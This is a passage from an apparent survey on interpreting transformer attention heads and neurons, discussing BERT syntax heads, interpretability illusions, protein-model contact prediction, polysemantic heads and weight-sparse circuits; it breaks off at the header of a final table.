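Knowing an algorithm for a task makes comparison easier, but the network may not use that algorithm. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, mention small networks trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Researchers fully understand this task, yet they found that different networks solve it with quite different algorithms.

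Some explanations can be tested without a complete algorithm to compare them with. For example, testing whether BERT needs head 8-10 for direct objects requires the right answers only for predictions that depend on the link between object and verb. Graichen and colleagues describe a similar experiment on Gemma 2B, a Google language model. The researchers had located a mechanism for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. When they steered the model's activations for Spanish sentences in a direction derived from English ones, the predicted Spanish verb switched between singular and plural. For this test, they needed to know only that a singular subject takes a singular verb, not the full grammar of Spanish.

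Prediction and intervention can therefore largely replace an answer key, at least where people know what the right output is. But they can't distinguish between two explanations that make the same predictions.

### Rules that agree on most sentences

Head 8-11 picks the noun that a determiner belongs to in 94.3% of cases. It might be following a cruder rule, such as "attend to the next noun" or "attend to the last noun in the next unbroken run of nouns". The table shows which word each rule picks for "the".

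| Text | Noun that "the" belongs to | Next noun | Last noun in the next run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the hot soup | soup | soup | soup |
| the tomato soup | soup | tomato | soup |
| the soup children like | soup | soup | children |

Phrases like "the hot soup" say nothing about which rule the head follows. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the shares of cases in which the head's choice matches two different rules, and let $d$ be the share of cases in which the rules themselves disagree. Then

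$$|A_1 - A_2| \le d$$

because the head can match one rule and miss the other only where the rules differ. If $d$ is small, a high score for one rule is also a high score for the other.

The next-noun rule is probably wrong for head 8-11. Compounds like "tomato soup" are common in the Wall Street Journal, so a head that followed this rule would make many errors, though Clark and colleagues did not report how many. The other crude rule is much harder to exclude. If phrases like "the soup children like" made up 0.5% of the cases, a head that followed that rule perfectly would still score 99.5% on determiners. In a sample of 1,000 determiners, only five could show whether the head follows the rule, and head 8-11 makes about 57 errors per 1,000 anyway.

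A positional baseline rules out only fixed distance as a rival explanation, and every other rival needs its own control. In an invented language, a researcher can put the third kind of phrase into half of the sentences, which raises $d$ to 50%. The researcher can also leave such phrases out of the training data and use them only in the test, to see which rule the network learned when the training data fit either one. For BERT, researchers have to find or construct the deciding sentences after training.

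Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied attention heads that help Pythia models work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", which is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, heads 3-1 and 3-2 attended from "lamb" to the informative word before it. But the informative word came directly before the noun in every sentence, so a head that always attends to the previous word would have shown much the same pattern.

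Rivière and Trott then added two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", and found a difference between two heads that had seemed to do the same thing. Head 3-1 still attended to "friendly", while head 3-2 attended mainly to "of". (In the original sentences, head 3-2 gave more weight to informative words than to previous words in general, so it isn't purely a previous-word head.) Neither head worked for all kinds of clue. When a verb settled the meaning, as in "He swung the bat", mostly different heads attended to it. A larger Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, had several heads that attended to the informative word regardless of its position or part of speech.

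They also disabled the heads by setting the matrices that produce their queries and keys to zero. They scored each model by how well the distances between its vectors for two uses of an ambiguous word matched people's ratings of how related the uses are. In the small model, disabling heads 3-1 and 3-2, separately or together, removed about 21 percentage points more of the intact model's score than disabling other heads in the same layer, but the effect was tiny in the larger model.

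Head 3-2 mattered for the score late in training, even though the altered phrases suggest that it attends mostly to whatever word comes before the noun. Rivière and Trott had human ratings only for the original sentences, where the informative word is the one before the noun, so the ablation couldn't show whether the head mattered because it finds the informative word or because it finds the previous word. Even with ablation, finding out what the model needs a head for requires sentences where the candidate explanations make different predictions.

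### Grammar without meaning

Grammar and meaning also coincide. Soup is the object in "eat the soup", but it is also something people eat, so a network could connect "eat" and "soup" without using grammar.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used made-up words to separate grammar from meaning. Wherever they had a suitable substitute, they replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an English treebank's test sentences with invented words that had the right endings. The results resemble the "slithy toves" of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The grammatical links stay the same, so a probe that reads only grammar from a model's vectors should do equally well on both versions.

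They trained probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then tested them on the nonsense. For one probe, the score fell by an average of 15.4 UUAS points, but BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only each word's own vector and position. For a second probe, which estimates how many grammatical links separate two words, BERT's lead over a simple baseline that does not use the words shrank by 53%, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than a chain linking each word to the next.

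Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew a conclusion about probes, not about how much grammar BERT knows. Their probes learned from ordinary sentences, where meaning is a useful clue, and might have relied more on grammar if they had trained on nonsense. The 77% that Clark and colleagues obtained may also depend partly on meaning, since their probe learned from ordinary sentences too and its word vectors carry information about meaning.

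In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) tested BERT's predictions by hiding a verb and checking whether BERT gave a higher probability to the form that agrees with the subject, such as "breaks" over "break" in "The plate near the glasses breaks". For each of nine sentence structures, they compared meaningful hand-built sentences, sentences from Wikipedia and nonsense sentences such as "The gift in the origins reflects".

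BERT chose the right verb form in most of the simple structures, even when the sentences were nonsense. It did poorly on sentences like "The prisons insist the surprise happens", but recovered when Lasri and colleagues added "that" after the first verb. It failed more seriously when an embedded phrase put a noun of the other number between subject and verb. Accuracy on nonsense sentences then fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, although BERT coped well with the meaningful versions. Replacing a single word reduced accuracy most when the word was near the verb, even if it belonged to a different clause. BERT often did better on Wikipedia sentences, which it had seen in training, than on the hand-built ones. Lasri and colleagues concluded that BERT relies partly on familiar word sequences.

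There is also some evidence from individual heads. *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examined GPT-2-small, which like BERT-base has 144 heads, and reports that 18 of them are good at detecting whether a noun suits a verb, even when the two have no grammatical link. In *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, McGee and Blank (2024) found evidence that heads specialising in a grammatical relation are also influenced by other information, such as meaning. If head 8-10 worked partly like this, it would attend to the verb that best suits the noun, which in ordinary text is usually the right verb anyway. Running it on Jabberwocky sentences would be a simple test.

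But a failure on such a test would be hard to interpret. BERT's training contained nothing like these sentences, so a head might fail because it relies on meaning, or because the strange words disrupted the layers below it. Success would be more informative, since the head would have found the right verb without relying on meaning. Invented languages avoid the problem because the researcher can make any combination of words ordinary in them.

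### The same neuron in four corpora

The experiments so far change sentences deliberately, but explanations can also fail when researchers only switch from one collection of ordinary text to another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for BERT's neurons in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They define a neuron as one of the 768 numbers in the final vector of [CLS], and its activation as the value of that number. They ran an unmodified BERT-base on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most.

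Neuron 221 seemed easy to understand within any one corpus, but each corpus led to a different explanation. Among the Quora questions, it responded most to ones about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, it responded most to sentences about dated events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, it responded most to sentences about characters taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

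Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how common this was by having two annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, and others the top sentences for a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers. The rest contained random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were random.

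| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern (%) | Neither did (%) | They disagreed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Highest value in a random direction | 33 | 82 | 0 | 18 |
| At random | 29 | 14 | 48 | 38 |

The patterns in the sentences that activated a neuron most were real, in the sense that random sets of sentences rarely had them. But a neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, and random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron has its own function.

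Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. First, the corpora occupy regions of BERT's vector space so different that a simple classifier can usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences farthest along a given direction are therefore probably neighbours and may have a lot in common, but this doesn't mean that the direction represents what they share, and in another corpus the farthest sentences will be different. Third, people see patterns too readily. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

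Some meanings do hold across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences of each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the patterns found in one corpus did not hold in all four.

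A larger and more varied set of inputs may not solve the problem. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) tested neurons from every layer on BERT's entire vocabulary, one word at a time. They compared the word that activated each neuron most with an artificial input that they had adjusted until the activation stopped rising. The best word reached only about 3% of the artificial input's activation, and the artificial inputs did not resemble any word. They concluded that the most activating word is a poor guide to what a neuron encodes. The 3% may exaggerate the problem, because BERT never receives such inputs when it processes text, and what a neuron does with real words is arguably what matters. But the result is consistent with the view of Bolukbasi and colleagues that single neurons rarely stand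 for single words or ideas.

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons, not attention heads, and the best evidence about heads doesn't depend on top examples. The score for direct objects, for instance, counts every direct object in the treebank, including those where the head fails, and Limisiewicz and colleagues found that it holds up on a different corpus. The illusion is a greater threat to claims based on a few striking attention patterns, such as those about semantic roles. It is also a reason for caution about what head 8-10 does with words other than direct objects, which the score doesn't cover.

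### Simplified models on new data

An explanation of a network is always simpler than the network. Friedman and colleagues asked whether a simplified version that behaves like the original on familiar data would also do so on new data. They used artificial data, which let them decide exactly what was new. Their networks had two layers with one head each and learned to complete sequences of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] { } )", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. When a bracket has to close, the head in the second layer attends to the most recent bracket that is still open.

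Friedman and colleagues simplified this head by reducing its queries and keys to the few dimensions along which they vary most, a common step in interpreting networks. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements of brackets that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfectly accurate but the simplified network often gave different answers, so anyone who had studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the original could do.

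One likely reason is that the dimensions with the most variation are not necessarily the most important ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only two dimensions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

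Friedman and colleagues also simplified the second head by replacing its attention weights with a single weight of 1 on the most-attended token. The BERT studies simplify heads in the same way when they treat the most-attended word as the head's prediction. The simplified version matched the original on every test except sequences with deeper nesting than in training, where it was slightly more accurate. In these sequences, the original sometimes put its largest weight on the right bracket but gave so much weight to other tokens that it still made the wrong prediction. A researcher who recorded only the most-attended token would have counted these cases as successes.

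The results were less uniform on real computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained slightly larger networks on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying one head at a time changed more predictions in the new languages than in Java, but deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The effect also depended on what the network had to predict. It was small for spaces and Java keywords, which can usually be predicted from nearby text. For names that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original network to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in a new language. That head seems to copy earlier text, which requires precise attention.

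These networks were all small, and Friedman and colleagues caution that larger language models may differ. Still, the bracket experiments show that an explanation can mislead even when the data is artificial, though the mistake is easier to find because researchers can generate cases that were certainly absent from training and know the correct answer to each. With BERT, it is hard even to say which sentences are new in the relevant sense. Artificial inputs can also be too narrow. Friedman and colleagues cite retina research in which tests with simple bars and grids did not reveal that some cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background.

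### Proteins: natural data with measured answers

Protein models help show which of these problems matters most, because their training data is natural but researchers can measure part of the structure behind it. A protein is a chain of amino acids, mostly of 20 common kinds, which biologists write as a string of letters. The chain folds, so amino acids far apart in the string can end up next to each other. Laboratories have measured the shapes of many proteins, so researchers know which of their amino acids are in contact, usually defined as within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other.

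Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, applied the methods of the BERT studies to five transformers that had trained only on such strings. For each head, they took all the attention weights above 0.3 and calculated

$$p = \frac{\text{number of these weights that link a pair in contact}}{\text{number of these weights}}$$

Vig and colleagues counted only contacts at least six positions apart, so a head could not score well by attending to neighbouring positions. Only 1.3% of pairs in the data are in contact. In the best head of each model, $p$ was between 44.5% and 63.2%. In the model with the same design as BERT-base, the best head was 12-4, with 44.7%. They also compared the heads with versions with shuffled weights, and corrected for the number of heads they tried.

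This is a strong result, and it doesn't depend on a theory of grammar. Nobody disputes that a protein has a shape, but measuring the result still involves some conventions. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, points out that another group used a cutoff of 10 ångströms, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

Cues also coincide in proteins. Vig and colleagues found a head, 11-6, that directs 49% of its strong attention to binding sites, where the protein attaches to other molecules, and 64% to places where the cell chemically modifies the protein after making it. These add up to more than 100%, so some of the attention must go to places that are both, and we can't tell from the percentages which property the head responds to. Vig and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely associative" and do not claim that the models use these heads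 to make predictions. *Sampling at intermediate temperatures is optimal for training large language models* (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that the training conditions that favour learning protein sequences are not the ones that make attention most similar to the contacts.

Later work used the measured contacts to choose heads and test them on new proteins. Thorstenson ranked the heads of several models on only ten proteins with known shapes and averaged the attention of the best ones. In nearly all the models that learn from both sides of a hidden amino acid, this average predicted contacts at least as well as a method that substitutes every possible amino acid at every position and records how the model's output changes. But the precision of both methods dropped by 30 to 36 percentage points on 29 proteins that researchers had published after the models' training data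 was collected and that didn't closely resemble known sequences. Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on how much overlap with the training data had improved earlier results, since the new proteins may be harder. The original sample was still narrow, but the measured contacts let researchers quantify that problem.

Known contacts let researchers check a protein model's predictions, but not how the model reaches them. Biologists have long predicted contacts from coevolution. When a mutation changes one of two touching amino acids, a second mutation often changes the other to compensate, so the two positions vary together across related proteins. Classical programs line up related proteins and look for such pairs. Because protein models predict contacts well, many researchers have inferred that the models detect coevolution in the same way. A model could also recognise which particular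 amino acids tend to go together, and on natural proteins both mechanisms would give accurate predictions.

In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) found a way to separate them. They renamed the amino acids consistently in all the related proteins, as in a letter-substitution code. If every K becomes an R and every R becomes a W, two positions that used to vary together still do. They proved that the classical method must return the same contacts after such a change. The table shows what percentage of its original predicted contacts each method kept.

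| Method | Letters renamed at random (%) | Letters swapped with chemically similar ones (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical program | 100 | 100 |
| ESM-2 | 1.5 | 65.5 |
| MSA Transformer | 14.7 | 53.6 |
| AMPLIFY | 5.6 | 41.4 |

For ESM-2, a widely used protein model, 1.5% is about what chance would give. On ubiquitin, a well-known protein, ESM-2's precision fell from 73.7% to 5.3%, while the classical program stayed at 31.6%. The swaps between similar amino acids changed fewer positions, so Batra and Keluskar also ran a control on another protein, cytochrome c. Swapping similar amino acids at 76 of its 104 positions preserved 69.9% of the predicted contacts, while random substitutions at the same positions preserved 1.3%.

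The renamed proteins may be too unfamiliar for the models to process, just as Jabberwocky sentences may be for BERT. Batra and Keluskar reply that unfamiliarity can't explain everything, because ESM-2 assigned about the same low probability to sequences with six letters renamed at random as to those with all twenty renamed, yet it kept 35.4% of its contacts with six and only 1.5% with twenty. ESM-2 may still have learned about coevolution in a form tied to particular letters, much as a fluent reader of English knows the grammar but can't find the direct object in an encoded sentence. This explanation is less plausible for MSA Transformer, because its input includes the related proteins, all renamed in the same way, and the classical program can still find the contacts in them. So the experiment rules out the claim that these models compute contacts from coevolution alone, whatever the letters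 are, but not that coevolution plays a part.

For years, researchers had excellent measurements of protein contacts and could still misjudge how the models worked. They discovered the error by changing the input in a way that let them calculate in advance what one of the proposed mechanisms would do. This suggests that Allen-Zhu and Li are right that knowing an algorithm is valuable, but that it can be one of several candidates to test and need not fully explain the data. For BERT's direct-object head, treebanks already provide much of the check that measured contacts provide for proteins, despite their disagreements over the "'s" and prepositions. A better treebank would probably help less than a set of sentences in which the object's verb, the nearest verb and the most plausible verb are three different words.

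## Can one head do several jobs?

Even if head 8-10 does track direct objects, it also updates all the other words in a text. The BERT studies mostly give each head a single label, but the results of Clark and colleagues already cast doubt on that practice. Head 4-10 is their best head for four relations, as in "was eaten", "will eat", "hot soup" and "tomato soup". It could be doing four jobs, but the dependent comes before its parent in all four examples, so it may be doing only one, such as linking a word to the main word of the phrase it introduces. We can't determine which from accuracy scores for separate relations.

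### More regularities than heads

There is good reason to expect a head in BERT to do more than one job. The model has 144 heads and learned from 3.3 billion words. To guess a hidden word in that text, it helps to know dozens of grammatical relations, which surnames follow which first names, how people write dates and addresses, which quotation marks still need closing, and set phrases from thousands of subjects. Training rewards only correct guesses, however the work is divided among the heads. A head can easily behave differently from token to token, because a digit and an adjective produce different queries, which can match different keys.

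According to *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit*, it is hard to tell whether a head that looks uninterpretable in a model of natural language does several jobs or contributes to a job that several heads share. An artificial task can be far smaller. For the two-head bracket networks of Friedman and colleagues, a single rule gives the right answer for every closing bracket.

### Polysemantic heads and superposition

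A head or neuron is polysemantic if it serves several unrelated functions. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions of some features must partly overlap.

Suppose a vector of two numbers has to record whether a passage contains a verb, a date or a song title. The verb has the direction (1, 0), the date has (0, 1), and the song title has (0.6, 0.8). A later layer detects a feature if the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction is above 0.9.

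| What the passage contains | Vector | Reading for verb | Reading for date | Reading for song title |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Date | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Song title | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Verb and date | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The song title's direction overlaps heavily with those of the verb and the date, so a verb alone produces a song-title reading of 0.6. This causes an error only when a verb and a date occur together without a song title, and the layer wrongly detects one. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together, as in natural text, where most of the thousands of possible features are absent from any given passage.

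However, a polysemantic head need not involve superposition, as Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis*. A neuron in a feed-forward network can write along only one direction, so if it responds to both verbs and dates, later layers need the output of other neurons to distinguish them. A head in BERT-base can write along 64 independent directions. It could use one for verbs and another for dates, and later layers could then distinguish the two from that head's output alone.

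### Roles that share a head in BERT

The most systematic count of roles in BERT comes from Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*. Earlier studies had used a different test for each kind of head, whereas Pande and colleagues used one score for four roles. For each role and each token *i*, they first listed the tokens that a head with this role should attend to:

- local: the tokens at most two positions away
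- syntactic: the tokens that an automatic parser links to *i* as subject, object or modifier
- delimiter: [CLS] and [SEP]
- block: the tokens in the same sentence.

The score compares the average weight on the listed tokens, $S_i$, with the average weight on all $n$ tokens of the input. Since the weights sum to 1, the latter is $1/n$, and the score becomes

$$\beta_i = \frac{n}{|S_i|} \sum_{j \in S_i} \alpha_{ij}$$

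A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 for every role. In a 60-token input, a head that gives 10% of its weight to the one syntactically related token scores 6 for the syntactic role.

Pande and colleagues trained their own BERT-base on Wikipedia and a collection of books, then trained it further on two paraphrase tasks, one task matching questions with answers and one sentiment task. They scored every head on 1,000 inputs from each task. Because a few extreme inputs can inflate an average, they gave a head a role only if a one-sided z-test showed that its mean score was above 3 (p < 0.05). They chose 3 because the mean of all the scores was about 2.8.

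The significance test probably changed few labels. With 1,000 inputs, a head whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 passes if its average exceeds about 3.16. Only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, so nearly all the heads clearly passed or clearly failed.

On average over the four tasks, 73% of the heads had the delimiter role, and only 9% had no role. Of the syntactic heads, 71% were also local, though this varied from 42% to 89% by task. Block heads overlapped little with the local and syntactic ones. When Pande and colleagues divided the roles more finely into nine, one head in the middle of the network had eight of them on the question-answering task. In three of the four tasks, heads with many roles were most common in the middle layers, which also contain most of the heads that match grammar.

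The overlap between local and syntactic roles is weak evidence that these heads do several jobs. In "eat the soup", the verb is two positions before its object, so it is both a nearby token and a syntactically related one, and a head that attends from "soup" to "eat" gets both labels for a single link. Pande and colleagues give this explanation themselves. Heads that track subjects tended to attend to the next tokens, and heads that track objects tended to attend to the previous ones, as expected from English word order.

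A head like 8-10, which combines syntactic and delimiter roles, looks more like it does two jobs, because a verb is never a [SEP]. But if attending to [SEP] is a way of doing nothing, the head has only one job and attends to [SEP] when that job doesn't apply.

The threshold is also lenient. In a 60-token input, a head scores 3 by putting 5% of its attention on a single syntactic token, 15% on three delimiters, or 25% on five local tokens, so it can earn all three labels with less than half of its attention. The scores themselves seem inflated. By the formula, a head that attends only within its own sentence averages about 2 on any input with two sentences, so no head should qualify for the block role. Some did, so Pande and colleagues presumably counted padding (empty positions added to short inputs) in the input length, which would raise the scores for every role.

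### A head with three behaviours

Better evidence comes from Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model from Anthropic that generates text. Luger and colleagues examined heads in this model on a broad sample of text. Earlier work had found that a head in one of the first layers helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On the broad sample, the same head also attended from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the model splits into those two tokens, and did the same for other years. It also linked the pieces of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers looked at.

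To check whether the three behaviours also differ inside the head, Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs for the strongest links and plotted each along the few dimensions in which it varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. A single rule that only looks like three behaviours should not produce such clusters, but the researchers treat these plots as a source of hypotheses, not as proof. They propose a more direct test, which they did not run, of building a separate head for each behaviour and seeing whether the three together reproduce the original.

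Another head, in the middle layers, seems to do one general job rather than several. Earlier work had described it as selecting the right answer in multiple-choice questions, but the examples that activated it most included dialogues and sentiment classification, and no multiple-choice questions. This time the queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. The model has a feature that marks a correct answer and others that mark relevant content in different settings. These features are nearly perpendicular in the vectors entering the head, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. For the line-width head's years behaviour, in contrast, the closest features were all about years. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selecting head retrieves the content that the model is about to repeat, but they can't yet describe this job precisely enough to test it.

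Head 4-10 in BERT could be either kind. Comparing its queries and keys for auxiliaries with those for adjectives would be a reasonable start.

Even a behaviour that is obvious in constructed sentences can be hard to recognise in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in a country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, a third head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. In ordinary text, many examples didn't fit this pattern. In one, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The link from "Ivory" to "a" was apparently the same behaviour, though nobody could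 have recognised it from the words alone.

### Two meanings or one word?

Some neurons may appear polysemantic only because they respond to a word with several senses. If a neuron responds to "bank" in a text about loans and in one about rivers, a researcher may conclude that it combines two unrelated concepts, when it only responds to the word. To measure how much this matters, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, chose 407 words with at least two clearly different senses. They compared the activations of feed-forward neurons for four kinds of pairs: the same word in the same sense, the same word in different senses, synonyms, and unrelated words.

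In all nine models, including BERT-base, the same word in different senses produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{similarity}_{\text{same word, other sense}} - \text{similarity}_{\text{synonyms}}}{\text{similarity}_{\text{same word, same sense}} - \text{similarity}_{\text{unrelated words}}}$$

A positive value means that a shared word contributes more than a shared meaning. In BERT-base, the value falls from 0.66 in the first layer to 0.21 in the last, presumably because the intended sense is resolved across the layers. The outputs of attention heads followed the same order in every layer of every model.

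The objection reduces the amount of polysemanticity but doesn't remove it. When the inputs were ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. But correcting for this in GPT-2 reclassified only 6.5% of such neurons in one middle layer and 10.4% on average over all layers. Ait Hou and Hwa consider these figures lower bounds, since they corrected only for the neurons most closely tied to each word, and they don't deny that superposition exists. A repeated word also can't explain the line-width head, whose three behaviours involve digits, word pieces and line breaks.

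### Splitting a layer into thousands of units

If heads are the wrong unit, researchers can look for a better one. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained replacements for the attention layers of two existing models, Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia, about 6,000 small units replace the 12 heads of a layer, and in Llama about 32,000 replace 32. Each unit has its own attention pattern, but its output always lies along one direction $w^h$, so only the strength $z_i^h$ varies:

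$$y_i \approx \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w^h, \qquad z_i^h = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h$$

Here $v_j^h$ is a single number computed from token *j*. For each token, only the $K$ strongest units contribute, where $K$ is 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Training adjusts the units to bring their sum as close as possible to the original layer's output.

Many of the units have narrow functions. Some units in Pythia respond to Apple and its products, to Russian words, to the phrase "public static" in Java code, or to years of birth and death. Others complete a surname that has already appeared in the text. Llama has units for arithmetic. Given "36+62=", one unit responds if the first number is between 27 and 43, another if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third if it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more units identify 62 in a similar way.

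To evaluate the units on a larger scale, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write a description of each one from eight texts that activated it strongly. GPT-4o then used the description to predict the unit's activations on four more such texts and four random ones. They did the same with features from sparse autoencoders, an established method that breaks a layer's output into features without modelling the attention that produced it. In 24 comparisons across Pythia's layers, the units scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. So the units are about as easy to describe as autoencoder features. This is a modest test, since half of its texts activate the unit strongly, and the unit's behaviour is likely to be clearest on those.

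The replacement leaves about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Most of the units are never active. Those that are active don't have fully independent attention patterns, because groups of 64 units in Pythia and 128 in Llama share queries and keys. The replacement also has eight times as many parameters as the layer it is meant to explain. Its attention patterns may differ from those of the original heads. When He and colleagues forced the units to use the original heads' queries and keys, the unexplained variance rose to 12.4%.

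The units do give a way to ask whether a job can be spread over several heads. For each unit in Pythia, He and colleagues counted how many of the original heads it takes to account for 90% of the unit's output. For about half of the units one head was enough, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (Their main text gives a lower figure, with only about 25% of units spread over several heads.)

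Luger and colleagues nonetheless write that they know of no confirmed case of a feature spread over several heads in a real language model. They want an example in which the heads make sense only as a group. Most of He and colleagues' evidence doesn't meet that standard. For instance, one unit predicts "you" when a familiar phrase recurs, and it draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5. But both heads are known to continue repeated phrases, so they may be doing the same job twice.

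Counting units also doesn't give the number of jobs. A unit can write in only one direction, so a general behaviour such as copying has to be split into many units, one for surnames, another for abbreviations, another for Italian. Luger and colleagues suspect that such a behaviour is better understood as a whole.

Several heads can also do one job together. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six first-layer heads of GPT-2 Small that attend broadly to the preceding text. Their combined output is close to a weighted sum over the words in that text, and neurons in the same layer use this sum to detect the kind of text. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "Colour" and "Labour" push its activation in one direction, while "color" and "Texas" push it in the other. Someone studying just one of these heads would see only a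 rough average over the preceding text and miss what the heads do together.

### Training with most weights at zero

Researchers can train a model to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling it afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with transformers that predict the next token of Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

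Researchers tested sparse and ordinary models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected model parts) that still performs well when the rest of the model is frozen at its average values. They set a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. When the two kinds of model predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

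The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string. This task uses one of the head's query-key channels and one of its value channels, so the others are available for other tasks. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

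Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One of its heads measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, the signal should weaken as the list gets longer, and the model should fail on long nested lists. The full model and ordinary models of similar ability did fail this way. Predicting this unexpected error makes the explanation much more convincing than if it only fit the examples it came from.

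Sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model. Sparsity also did not remove polysemanticity altogether. Some parts of the circuits have just one function across all the training text, but others also serve unrelated tasks, especially in the more complex circuits.

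Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing ones. They trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its internal values into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

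A small circuit may still misrepresent the model. The search favors any small set of parts that can do the task alone, even if the full network does it differently. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting the circuit severely damages performance, but they accept that freezing the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces their main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations".

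Circuits are also tied to a task, and the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore looked for descriptions that hold on all the kinds of text a model was trained on. They set weights to zero one at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for when each weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect and the places it excluded accounted for at most 25%. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a rule that passed.

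| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples, reliably |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
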